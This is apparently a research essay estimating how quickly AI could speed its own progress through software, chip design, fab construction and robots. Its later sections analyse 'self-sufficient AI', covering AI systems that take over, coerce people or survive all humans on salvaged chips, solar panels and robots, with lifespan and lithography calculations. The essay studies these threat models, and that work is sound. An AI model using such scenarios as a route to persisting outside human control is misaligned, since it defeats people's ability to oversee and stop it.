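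He estimates the ratio at 1.07 for efficiency, barely above the threshold, and 3.45 for capability. He then drew random values for his six inputs from plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both ratios exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of the draws. He warns that this percentage is not the probability of a runaway acceleration. The result depends mainly on how fast efficiency is improving. None of the draws in the slowest fifth led to a runaway acceleration, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

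The capability figure is uncertain because Tadepalli's estimate of how much research AI can do depends on the mix of short and long tasks in that research. He took this mix from 96 tasks that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses to measure how long a task AI can complete. METR chose those tasks for testing, and a real laboratory's work may contain many more long ones.

The efficiency figure has a different problem because Tadepalli divides the growth in efficiency only by the growth in staff. Staff grew about 2.4-fold a year, but AI companies were also buying much more computing power for experiments. If research effort as a whole grew threefold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the ratio falls from 1.07 to 0.84. Tadepalli acknowledges that his model leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments, which could decide whether an AI can improve itself on fixed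 hardware.

### Experiments need computing power too

Researchers need chips to test new training methods. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might produce ideas faster than they could test them.

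How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists measure that with the elasticity of substitution, σ, in a production function. If research labour L and computation C start at 1 and have equal weight, then

research output = (0.5 × C^p + 0.5 × L^p)^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/σ

At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of C × L. The table keeps computation at 1 and adds researchers.

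| Elasticity | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 2, labour replaces computation well | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |
| σ = 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| σ = 0.5, labour replaces computation poorly | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.00 |

With σ at 0.5, the first tenfold increase in researchers nearly doubles output, and all later increases together add very little. Any σ below 1 limits output in this way. Progress on fixed chips could then accelerate indefinitely only if new ideas made further ideas so much easier to find that even a constant number of human researchers could have sustained the acceleration. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider that implausible, and the record of other industries supports them.

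One argument for a high σ is that good researchers waste fewer experiments and can often learn from small ones. If a trial at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, a laboratory can run a thousand small trials with the compute needed for one full-size trial. The argument for a low σ is that some methods work in small models but fail in large ones, and only a large experiment will reveal the failure.

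Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies responded by using a lot more computation per employee, that suggests one can replace the other. The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

In their first version, they consider only computing power and estimate a σ of 2.58, which means that labour replaces computation very well. In the second, they assume that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, so each experiment needs more computing power over time. That estimate is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

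The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on what experiments are assumed to require. The higher estimate is also less stable. It falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only the years since 2020, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold that separates the two conclusions.

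The biggest weakness is that nobody outside the companies knows how much computing power went to research. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate of 90 per cent for experiments implies about nine times as much as for final training runs, although the two sources may divide the spending differently. Because the method depends only on changes, a wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but both estimates could be wrong if it changed.

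The assumption is especially problematic in the second version. If research always gets a third as much computation as training, the number of full-size experiments a company can run never changes, so the estimate depends on changes in staff numbers. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong.

More data of this kind still wouldn't show what happens when a company multiplies its research staff by a thousand while keeping the same chips, because no company has ever done so. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, which would test the question directly but be expensive. Using AI researchers instead of people would make the experiment cheaper.

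AI systems that do research also need chips to run. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for its own AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. When that share is tiny, the increase takes little computing power from other research. But if the supply of hardware is fixed, each additional AI researcher will eventually take chips away from the experiments it is supposed to design.

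### Improvements that need larger models

Some better algorithms help little except in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Hans Gundlach and others that algorithms improved by a factor of about 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year at the largest scale. Over five years, those rates compound to gains of about 8-fold and 98-fold.

Most forecasts assume that software and hardware simply multiply:

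capability = A × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation used for training. As an extreme alternative, Cunningham and colleagues propose

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

If A and T are both 100, each formula gives 10,000. If AI researchers then make the algorithms ten times better on the same hardware, the first formula gives 100,000, while the second still gives 10,000. Under the second formula, nobody could benefit from the better algorithms without more chips.

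The true relation probably lies between the two, since even small models have improved. Past research may also be a poor guide to research on fixed hardware, because companies expected more chips every year and so had good reason to look for methods that would work at larger scale. Without new chips, they would look for methods suited to the hardware they had. No one knows how many such methods remain to be found.

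### Whether the software loop sustains itself today

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether AI's contribution to research is already large enough for progress to accelerate with no growth in staff or computing power. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and multiply three quantities:

(return to research) × (extra research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of efficiency) > 1

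Efficiency is measured on a logarithmic scale. They take the return to research as 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put the last term at 6.5, so tripling efficiency raises the index by about seven points. The loop then sustains itself if each point adds at least 15 per cent to research effort, because seven points would triple the effort, which is enough to triple efficiency again.

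To estimate the actual effect, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave researchers no measurable help in February 2025. Anthropic's staff later reported that Mythos Preview, a model comparable to Opus 4.8, made them four times as productive. That works out to a productivity gain of about 9 per cent per point. A gain of seven points would then raise research effort by a factor of 1.9, but it needs to triple.

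On these numbers the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but the result depends on how fast efficiency improves, which is disputed. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency across all stages of AI development improves tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold would drop to about 7 per cent and the loop would already sustain itself.

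But the fourfold gain is probably too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable or productive, which comes to only 2 to 4 per cent a point, too little to meet either threshold. Both figures are self-reports, and people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing, so an average over the past year and a half may understate the effect of the next model.

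Even a self-sustaining loop of improvement might improve only some abilities. AI can practise extensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It might become extremely good at making training programs efficient without getting much better at medicine or management, which would weaken the claim that better software alone could transform the economy.

### What AI can do for chip design

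Chip design seems well suited to AI, since engineers do it on computers and can simulate the results. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has language models propose changes to a program and keeps the ones that score best. It found a way to remove unnecessary bits from a circuit that multiplies matrices in a forthcoming TPU, and Google's engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked. The gain was modest, since Google's ordinary design software found the same saving at a later stage. Whitfill and Wu report that AlphaEvolve's discoveries also cut the time to train a language model on existing chips by 1 per cent.

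Google has used an earlier system, AlphaChip, to arrange the blocks of circuitry on several generations of TPU. The company says AlphaChip can produce in hours a layout that used to take people weeks or months. Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested the method in 2023 and found that older techniques often did better. Google replied that the researchers had skipped the training on earlier chips that the method relies on. Google's continued use of AlphaChip suggests that its engineers find it useful, but layout is only one part of chip design.

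The table illustrates how faster design would affect the whole cycle. It assumes a year for design, four months for masks and the first wafers, two months for testing, and, following Davidson and colleagues' estimate, a year to make as many chips as already exist.

| Stage | Usual time | With design ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and checking the chip | 12 months | 1.2 months |
| Masks and first wafers | 4 months | 4 months |
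| Testing the first chips | 2 months | 2 months |
| Making as many chips as already exist | 12 months | 12 months |
| Total | 30 months | 19.2 months |

Making the design work ten times as fast shortens the cycle by about a third, and even if design took no time, the cycle would still take 18 months. AI could also save some of the physical time by catching more design mistakes, since a mistake that gets past the designers forces the company to order new masks and wait months for new wafers. A company could also get its own chips sooner by reserving more of the fab's output for one large training run.

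Better designs could raise computing power a lot without any new fab. Davidson and colleagues estimate that each doubling of hardware research has historically produced roughly five doublings in computation per dollar. But that estimate includes gains from finer manufacturing processes, which need new machines and often new factories. A new design made on an existing process has to compete for wafers with the chips it is meant to replace.

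### How much AI could speed up the factories

The most detailed sceptical estimate for chip production comes from an engineer who builds AI tools for a Samsung fab in the United States. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* covers a scenario in which an AI can do all office work at ten times human speed and there are capable humanoid robots. The engineer estimates that annual growth in chip output would rise from 7 per cent to between 8.4 and 9.1 per cent, and from 14 per cent to between 16.8 and 18.2 per cent for chips finer than 7 nm.

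Those numbers imply very little extra output at first. After three years at 9.1 per cent instead of 7, the world would be making about 6 per cent more chips. For advanced chips, even the highest estimate gives only about 11 per cent more.

The argument is that physical work takes up most of the time needed to build a fab and improve its yield. Construction takes 18 to 38 months, and the engineer expects better planning to save three to six months. An EUV lithography machine takes a year or more to arrive, then seven to nine months to assemble and install. Engineers then spend one to two years improving the yield. AI could find the cause of a fault much faster, but it would still have to send wafers through the fab to test the fix.

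The engineer expects even less from robots. Machines already move the wafers in a modern fab, and people mainly maintain and repair the equipment. A robot that fitted the wrong seal could ruin a very expensive machine, so the owners would test it for months before trusting it. Technicians are scarce, but a company can train one in a couple of months to two years, which is quicker than building a fab.

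The account of the physical delays is credible and fits Intel's experience with yield at 0.13 micron. The final percentages deserve less trust, because the engineer calls them a guess based on experience and does not calculate them from the delays. The post also gives ASML's output of EUV machines as about 65 a quarter in one place and 65 a year in another. The yearly figure is much closer to the 44 that ASML sold in 2024. The engineer used a language model heavily in the research and writing, and the post carries what looks like a moderators' notice against such work.

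A rough calculation gives a somewhat larger effect than the engineer's 20 to 30 per cent. In the middle of the engineer's ranges, a fab takes 28 months to build and 18 more to reach a good yield. If AI saved four and a half months of construction and halved the time spent on yield, the total would fall from 46 months to about 33. If output grew faster in the same proportion, its growth rate would rise by about 40 per cent, from 7 per cent to almost 10, which is still not explosive growth.

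A more serious problem is that the estimate barely accounts for money. Chipmakers have held back on building before because they feared another glut, and an AI that could do all office work would give them far more reason to build. TSMC has already increased its construction about fourfold without such an AI. ASML and its suppliers would still limit how quickly the new buildings could be filled with machines, but they could expand too if customers guaranteed orders.

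Counting chips also misses changes in what the chips can do. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's total AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. That is far faster than 14 per cent, partly because manufacturers moved capacity to AI and designers improved the chips. AI could improve chip designs further without speeding up construction. It could also raise poor yields at existing fabs. Going from 40 to 80 per cent would double a fab's output of working chips, although a fab already at 90 per cent has little left to gain.

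Davidson and colleagues reach a much more dramatic conclusion about chip production, largely because the robots they describe do more of the work. In their third loop, robots mine the materials, make the machines, and build the fabs as well as maintain them. Twice as many robots could build twice as many robots and factories, so output could grow exponentially, and faster still if the robots improved their own design. They think this loop has about an 80 per cent chance of accelerating by itself, if regulation and other human obstacles do not stop it.

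The two views conflict less than they appear to, because the engineer's estimate covers the next two to three years, while Davidson and colleagues describe what robots could eventually do. In one of their scenarios, progress starts at about the 2020–2024 pace and speeds up only later. Robots that can build an entire chip industry do not exist yet, and the first ones would have to work with the mines, toolmakers and fabs that people had already set up. For the first few years, almost every new chip would come from a factory that people had built or started building.

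## Could AI systems keep going without factories run by people?

If robots could build chip factories, AI's supply chain would no longer need people. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines AI systems as self-sufficient if they, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and studies whether AI could take over the world, wanted a milestone that people would argue about less than "artificial general intelligence", a label some already give to current models.

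The definition includes chip production because AI systems would eventually need it both to survive and to grow. Chips fail, so a population that can't replace them shrinks. To grow, AI systems could at first compress themselves to fit more copies on the same hardware, but Cotra expects such software gains to run out. After that, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into wafers, print chips, and build data centres and power plants to run the chips.

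Ability alone would not make AI systems self-sufficient. An AI might know how to run a power station through robots, but if people had kept that job, the robots might not exist when they were needed. Cotra doesn't expect such a gap between ability and use to last, because AI companies, fabs and toolmakers would all profit from automating their work. She doubts that regulation or habit would delay them by more than a couple of years.

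An AI can also be very powerful without being self-sufficient. Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control while people still did essential physical work. They would need to keep some people alive, though, because their power supply and hardware would otherwise fail.

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra later described three stages of automation. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines can produce anything at all without people. At "parity", losing the machines would cut output more than losing the people, and at "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. Adequacy might be enough to keep some AI running, but perhaps not much of it. If a fixed share of the chips fails each year, the stock shrinks or grows until

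stock = chips made per year ÷ share that fails per year

If machine-run fabs made the equivalent of 100,000 H100s a year and 9 per cent of all chips failed each year, the stock would settle at about 1.1 million. That is less than 4 per cent of the estimated 31 million in autumn 2026. The AI population could therefore lose most of its computing power and still survive.

### Robots and repair

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars, puts the chance at under 10 per cent within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

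Lee's main reason is that physical machines spread more slowly than people expect. Six years before the conversation, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from the company Starship delivered lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, and Lee suspects that repairs and low profits slowed its growth. He thinks that once a prototype humanoid robot has all the abilities of a person, it would take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

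Cotra replies that humanoid robots already exist but are not very useful, mainly because their software is poor. There is some evidence for this, since crude two-armed robots that students built for a few tens of thousands of dollars can cook a meal or vacuum a room when a person steers them. But cooking is a weak test of whether a robot could service an etching machine. Lee points to the human hand, which is full of touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it.

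The number of robots looks like a smaller obstacle than Lee suggests. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They warn against extending that trend, because most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. Instead, they consider what would happen if useful robots caused a rush of demand at the end of 2027.

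The time needed to build factories would limit humanoid production at first. A factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's estimate has six reducers of one common type, and the world makes about three million of these a year, enough for 500,000 robots. But reducers don't need clean rooms or nanometre precision, so their makers could expand much faster than chipmakers. Denain and Rivière think an output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. They assume that people run the factories, and they don't count any help from the robots.

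Lee's argument about repair is harder to answer. He gives the example of a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out. In the long run,

working robots = robots made per year × working life in years

Factories that make 10 million robots a year would keep about 190,000 working at any time if each robot lasted a week, and 50 million if each lasted five years. Repairs would keep short-lived robots working longer, and a new elbow motor costs less than a new robot, but somebody would still have to make and fit the motor.

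The number of robots an AI civilisation would need is uncertain. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She would like someone to count the people still required at every step of AI production. If the total fell to a few thousand, an AI could rely on a small group of coerced or willing people.

Lee doubts it would fall that far before robots could do everything. He expects specialised machines to take over 95 to 99 per cent of most jobs and leave the rest to people, because that is cheaper than building a humanoid robot. The remaining work would be scattered across the world, in mines, forests and crawl spaces and up telephone poles. If an AI needed something from a particular mine in Chile, it would need a worker at that mine. He does think an AI could direct a whole society through earpieces and head cameras, if people put up with it, a decade or more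 before robots could replace the people wearing them.

Denain and Rivière's figures make tens of millions of humanoids by 2036 look possible if the software arrives in the next few years, but they don't cover whether the robots would last. Cotra's date requires good software, durable bodies and automation of the whole supply chain within the same decade, so it looks optimistic even if each is plausible on its own.

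### Knowledge that is missing from the manuals

Lee also asks what would happen if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because much of what the workers know has never been written down. For instance, thousands of people in Taiwan each know which settings keep a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

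Cotra answers that AI companies badly want more chips, so they have a strong reason to train AI on these jobs while the workers are still there to learn from. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first, and improve by trial and error. Lee is not sure that automating a fab would be that valuable, since machines already do most of the routine work. If expertise is what limits new fabs, replacing workers who do routine tasks would not help much.

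Intel struggled to copy its own 1-micron process from one fab to another even with its experts available to help, which supports Lee. But restarting an undamaged fab should be easier than copying one, because the machines would still hold their recipes. Problems would start when a part wore out or a new batch of chemicals behaved differently.

The best-known case of lost manufacturing knowledge is Fogbank, a secret material used in US nuclear warheads. The United States stopped making it around 1989 and later needed more, but had kept few records, and most of the people who had made it had left. Engineers began re-creating the process in 2000 and succeeded only in 2008. They eventually learned that the material had depended on an impurity that modern purification removed from one of the ingredients. The original makers had not known that the impurity mattered.

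Since one material took eight years, Lee's estimate of "decades" for a whole industry is believable. But a large population of AI workers could investigate thousands of such problems at once, which a small weapons programme could not. Their progress would then depend more on how quickly they could run tests than on thinking, and a wafer takes weeks to get through a fab.

Mining is a smaller problem for an AI that only wants to replace broken chips than for one that wants to grow. Replacing 9 per cent of today's AI computing power every year with inefficient 0.13-micron chips would take only about 440 tonnes of silicon wafers, based on an estimate that it takes three 200 mm wafers to match one H100. An AI could salvage copper, steel and aluminium from abandoned cables and cars. It would be harder to get the full variety of materials that chipmaking needs, and to get them pure enough. Much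 of the world's purest quartz, used in the crucibles that hold molten silicon, comes from a few mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, which a hurricane shut down for weeks in 2024. An AI could use stockpiles of such materials for a while, but resists and some other chemicals spoil, so it would have to learn to make those early on.

### Living off the chips that already exist

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks an AI would not need to make new chips right away to survive without people. He imagines that everyone dies at once, leaving behind an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on one chip, draws power from a solar panel, and controls two robots. Whenever the robots salvage another chip and panel, they can start another copy of the AI. They can also repair each other and build more robots from scavenged parts. They can find usable graphics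 chips in nearby houses and far more in data centres. Byrnes grants that this growing population would need a long time before it could run a semiconductor supply chain, but he thinks existing chips would keep it going until then.

A critic replied that the electricity would run out first, because power stations and grids need constant attention. He said the grid would collapse within days and the AI would lose power within two weeks. He also expected the first really useful AI to need much more computing than one chip. Byrnes pointed out that he had specified solar panels for this reason. Installers usually wire rooftop panels to shut off when the grid fails, but Byrnes thought a good electrical engineer could get round that with car batteries and ordinary parts. The critic had overlooked the panels, and he conceded that an AI that had them could rebuild its supply chains from scratch, though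 painfully and slowly.

Byrnes's assumption is reasonable for a small start. An H100 with its share of a server draws about 1,000 watts continuously. A 400-watt rooftop panel averages perhaps 60 watts over a full day, so one H100 needs about 17 panels, roughly what fits on a house, plus batteries for the night. All 31 million H100-equivalents would need panels with a peak output of about 200 gigawatts, less than a tenth of what the world has installed. But most installed panels are far from the data centres, and the chips in a data centre also need links, cooling and power supplies. An AI that needed a whole data centre would have to prepare its own power supply before the grid failed.

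The two robots are a weaker part of the scenario. Another critic suspected that each robot made from salvaged car parts would be clumsier and less reliable than the one that built it, and that the work would wear out the original robots. An AI with thousands of factory-made robots would be in a much better position, because it could set some aside for spare parts.

How long existing chips could keep AI systems running depends on how fast the chips fail, and estimates vary widely. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reports that an unnamed Google architect expected heavily used GPUs to last one to three years. It also gives a failure rate of about 9 per cent of chips a year, based on Meta's training of Llama 3. In 54 days, Meta's 16,384 H100s had 148 interruptions from GPU faults and 72 from memory faults.

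That rate may overstate permanent failure, because some faulty chips work again after a restart or repair. *How long can Big Tech’s AI bet really last?* (2025) also gives 9 per cent, citing the data scientist David Bader, but his figure may come from the same training run. The article includes an estimate that AI chips physically last five to ten years. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) followed 1,168 Nvidia GPUs in one academic supercomputer for two and a half years. It measured errors and their effect on users' jobs, so it offers little evidence of how many chips would still work after ten years.

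The software engineer Sean Goedecke collected evidence that AI chips last longer. Google says it has run eight-year-old TPUs at full load. In February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said the company had never retired a server with A100 GPUs, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Some A100s may still have failed, because technicians can replace one GPU in a server, but the statement is hard to reconcile with a typical life of one to three years. Goedecke also found an anonymous comment about a university cluster that had lost less than 20 per cent of its GPUs in six years, or under 4 per cent a year.

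A chip's price is a poor guide to how long it will work. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) reports that the rent for an H100 had fallen about 70 per cent from its peak of more than $8 an hour, while people were still renting the older A100. Rents rose again during the shortage of 2026, although the chips were a year older. An owner may scrap a working chip because a new one does more with the same electricity, but an AI that couldn't get a new chip would keep using the old one.

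The table starts with 31 million H100-equivalents and applies each failure rate every year.

| Evidence | Yearly loss | Left after 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google architect, if half fail within two years | 29% | 970,000 | 30,000 | practically none |
| Meta's H100s | 9% | 12 million | 4.7 million | 280,000 |
| University cluster | under 4% | more than 21 million | nearly 15 million or more | nearly 5 million or more |

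At Meta's failure rate, the number of H100-equivalents still working after 50 years would be about 33 times the 8,500 that could train GPT-4 in three months. But nobody has run accelerators for even 20 years, and parts usually fail more often as they wear out. Power supplies and fans may fail before the chips do.

Byrnes expects an AI to keep irreplaceable chips clean and much cooler than their makers require. By a common rule of thumb, electronics last about twice as long for every 10 °C drop in temperature. The AI could also leave most of the chips switched off as spares. With this care, existing chips could plausibly last several decades, about as long as Lee thinks people would need to restart the industry.

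### Printing chips with electrons

Byrnes also thinks an AI could manage with a much simpler supply chain than the human one, which companies have designed to make chips cheaply. His main example is electron-beam lithography, the slow, maskless method that Fab2 plans to use in its miniature fabs. Electron-beam machines are closely related to scanning electron microscopes, and their beams can draw finer lines than EUV light can. Byrnes suggests an AI could make up for the low speed by filling square kilometres of warehouse with millions of these machines.

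No one seems to have designed such a supply chain in detail. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says that hardly anyone works out how long advanced AI would take to build a particular technology. The only public example it gives is Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system, which an economy with plenty of robots could double within weeks. For chips, at least the time needed to write the pattern with a beam is easy to calculate from the dose, area and beam current.

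A 300 mm wafer has an area of 707 square centimetres. If the pattern covers 30 per cent of it, an electron beam has to expose 212 square centimetres. At a dose of 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, that takes 21,200 microcoulombs. A beam of 100 nanoamperes delivers a tenth of a microcoulomb per second, so one layer takes 212,000 seconds, or about 59 hours. A modern optical scanner prints around 300 wafers an hour, so matching it would take nearly 18,000 of these electron-beam machines.

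The values are realistic but rather favourable. Commercial electron-beam machines can reach 100 nanoamperes, and at that current the beam is narrow enough for 0.13-micron features. The dose assumes a fast, modern resist. The simplest widely used resist, a form of acrylic plastic, typically needs about ten times the dose, which would raise the time from 59 hours to almost 25 days. An AI that chose this resist to simplify its chemistry would need about ten times as many machines for the same output.

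The next table gives the estimated number of machines needed to make 0.13-micron chips on 200 mm wafers, assuming the fast resist, no stoppages and perfect yield. One layer then takes about 26 hours, and all 25 take 27 days. The last column assumes that the electron beam draws only the five finest layers and that simpler optical machines print the rest.

| Purpose | Wafers a year | Machines for all 25 layers | Machines for five layers |
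|---|---|---|---|
| Match the planned output of TSMC's Fab 6 in 2001 | 602,000 | 45,000 | 9,000 |
| Replace 9% a year of 31 million H100-equivalents | 8.4 million | 630,000 | 125,000 |
| Replace 9% a year of 8,500 H100-equivalents | 2,300 | 170 | 35 |

Byrnes's "millions" is therefore about right for a civilisation that wanted to maintain all of today's AI computing power and lost half its chips to defects. At 25 square metres each, 630,000 machines would fill about 16 square kilometres. An AI that wanted only enough computing power to train GPT-4 would need fewer than 200 machines, which would fit in one large building. These figures leave out memory chips, which could easily double or triple the total.

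The 0.13-micron chips would also draw 55 to 100 times as much power as the H100s they replaced, so an AI with a small solar farm would do better to use finer transistors. Finer transistors would also reduce the time spent writing the patterns, because an H100 has about a hundredth of the area of the 0.13-micron chips that match it. Even if its finer lines required a beam ten times weaker and three times as many layers, the machines would spend less than a third as long writing it. But all the other steps in making the chip would become harder.

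Using many beams at once would speed up the machines. Photomask makers already use machines with more than 250,000 beams and a total current of roughly a microampere, which would cut the 59 hours to about six. The Dutch company Mapper Lithography, former parent of the Moscow sensor maker Mapper, wanted to print about ten wafers an hour this way, but it went bankrupt in 2018. The plate that splits and switches the beams is a complicated chip, so a multi-beam machine lacks much of the simplicity that makes single-beam machines attractive.

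An AI that used slow lithography would still have to build and run dozens of other kinds of machine. Minimal Fab's sealed capsules do suggest, though, that keeping wafers clean could be simpler at low volume.

Cotra and Byrnes both mention ways to do without silicon factories. Cotra thinks highly intelligent systems might direct people and robots in laboratory research and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Byrnes suggests growing brain-like computers in vats from plants and oxygen. Lee doesn't rule out such technology but thinks it could take decades to develop. The existence of brains shows that such computers are physically possible, but not how to design one or how long an AI would take to learn how.
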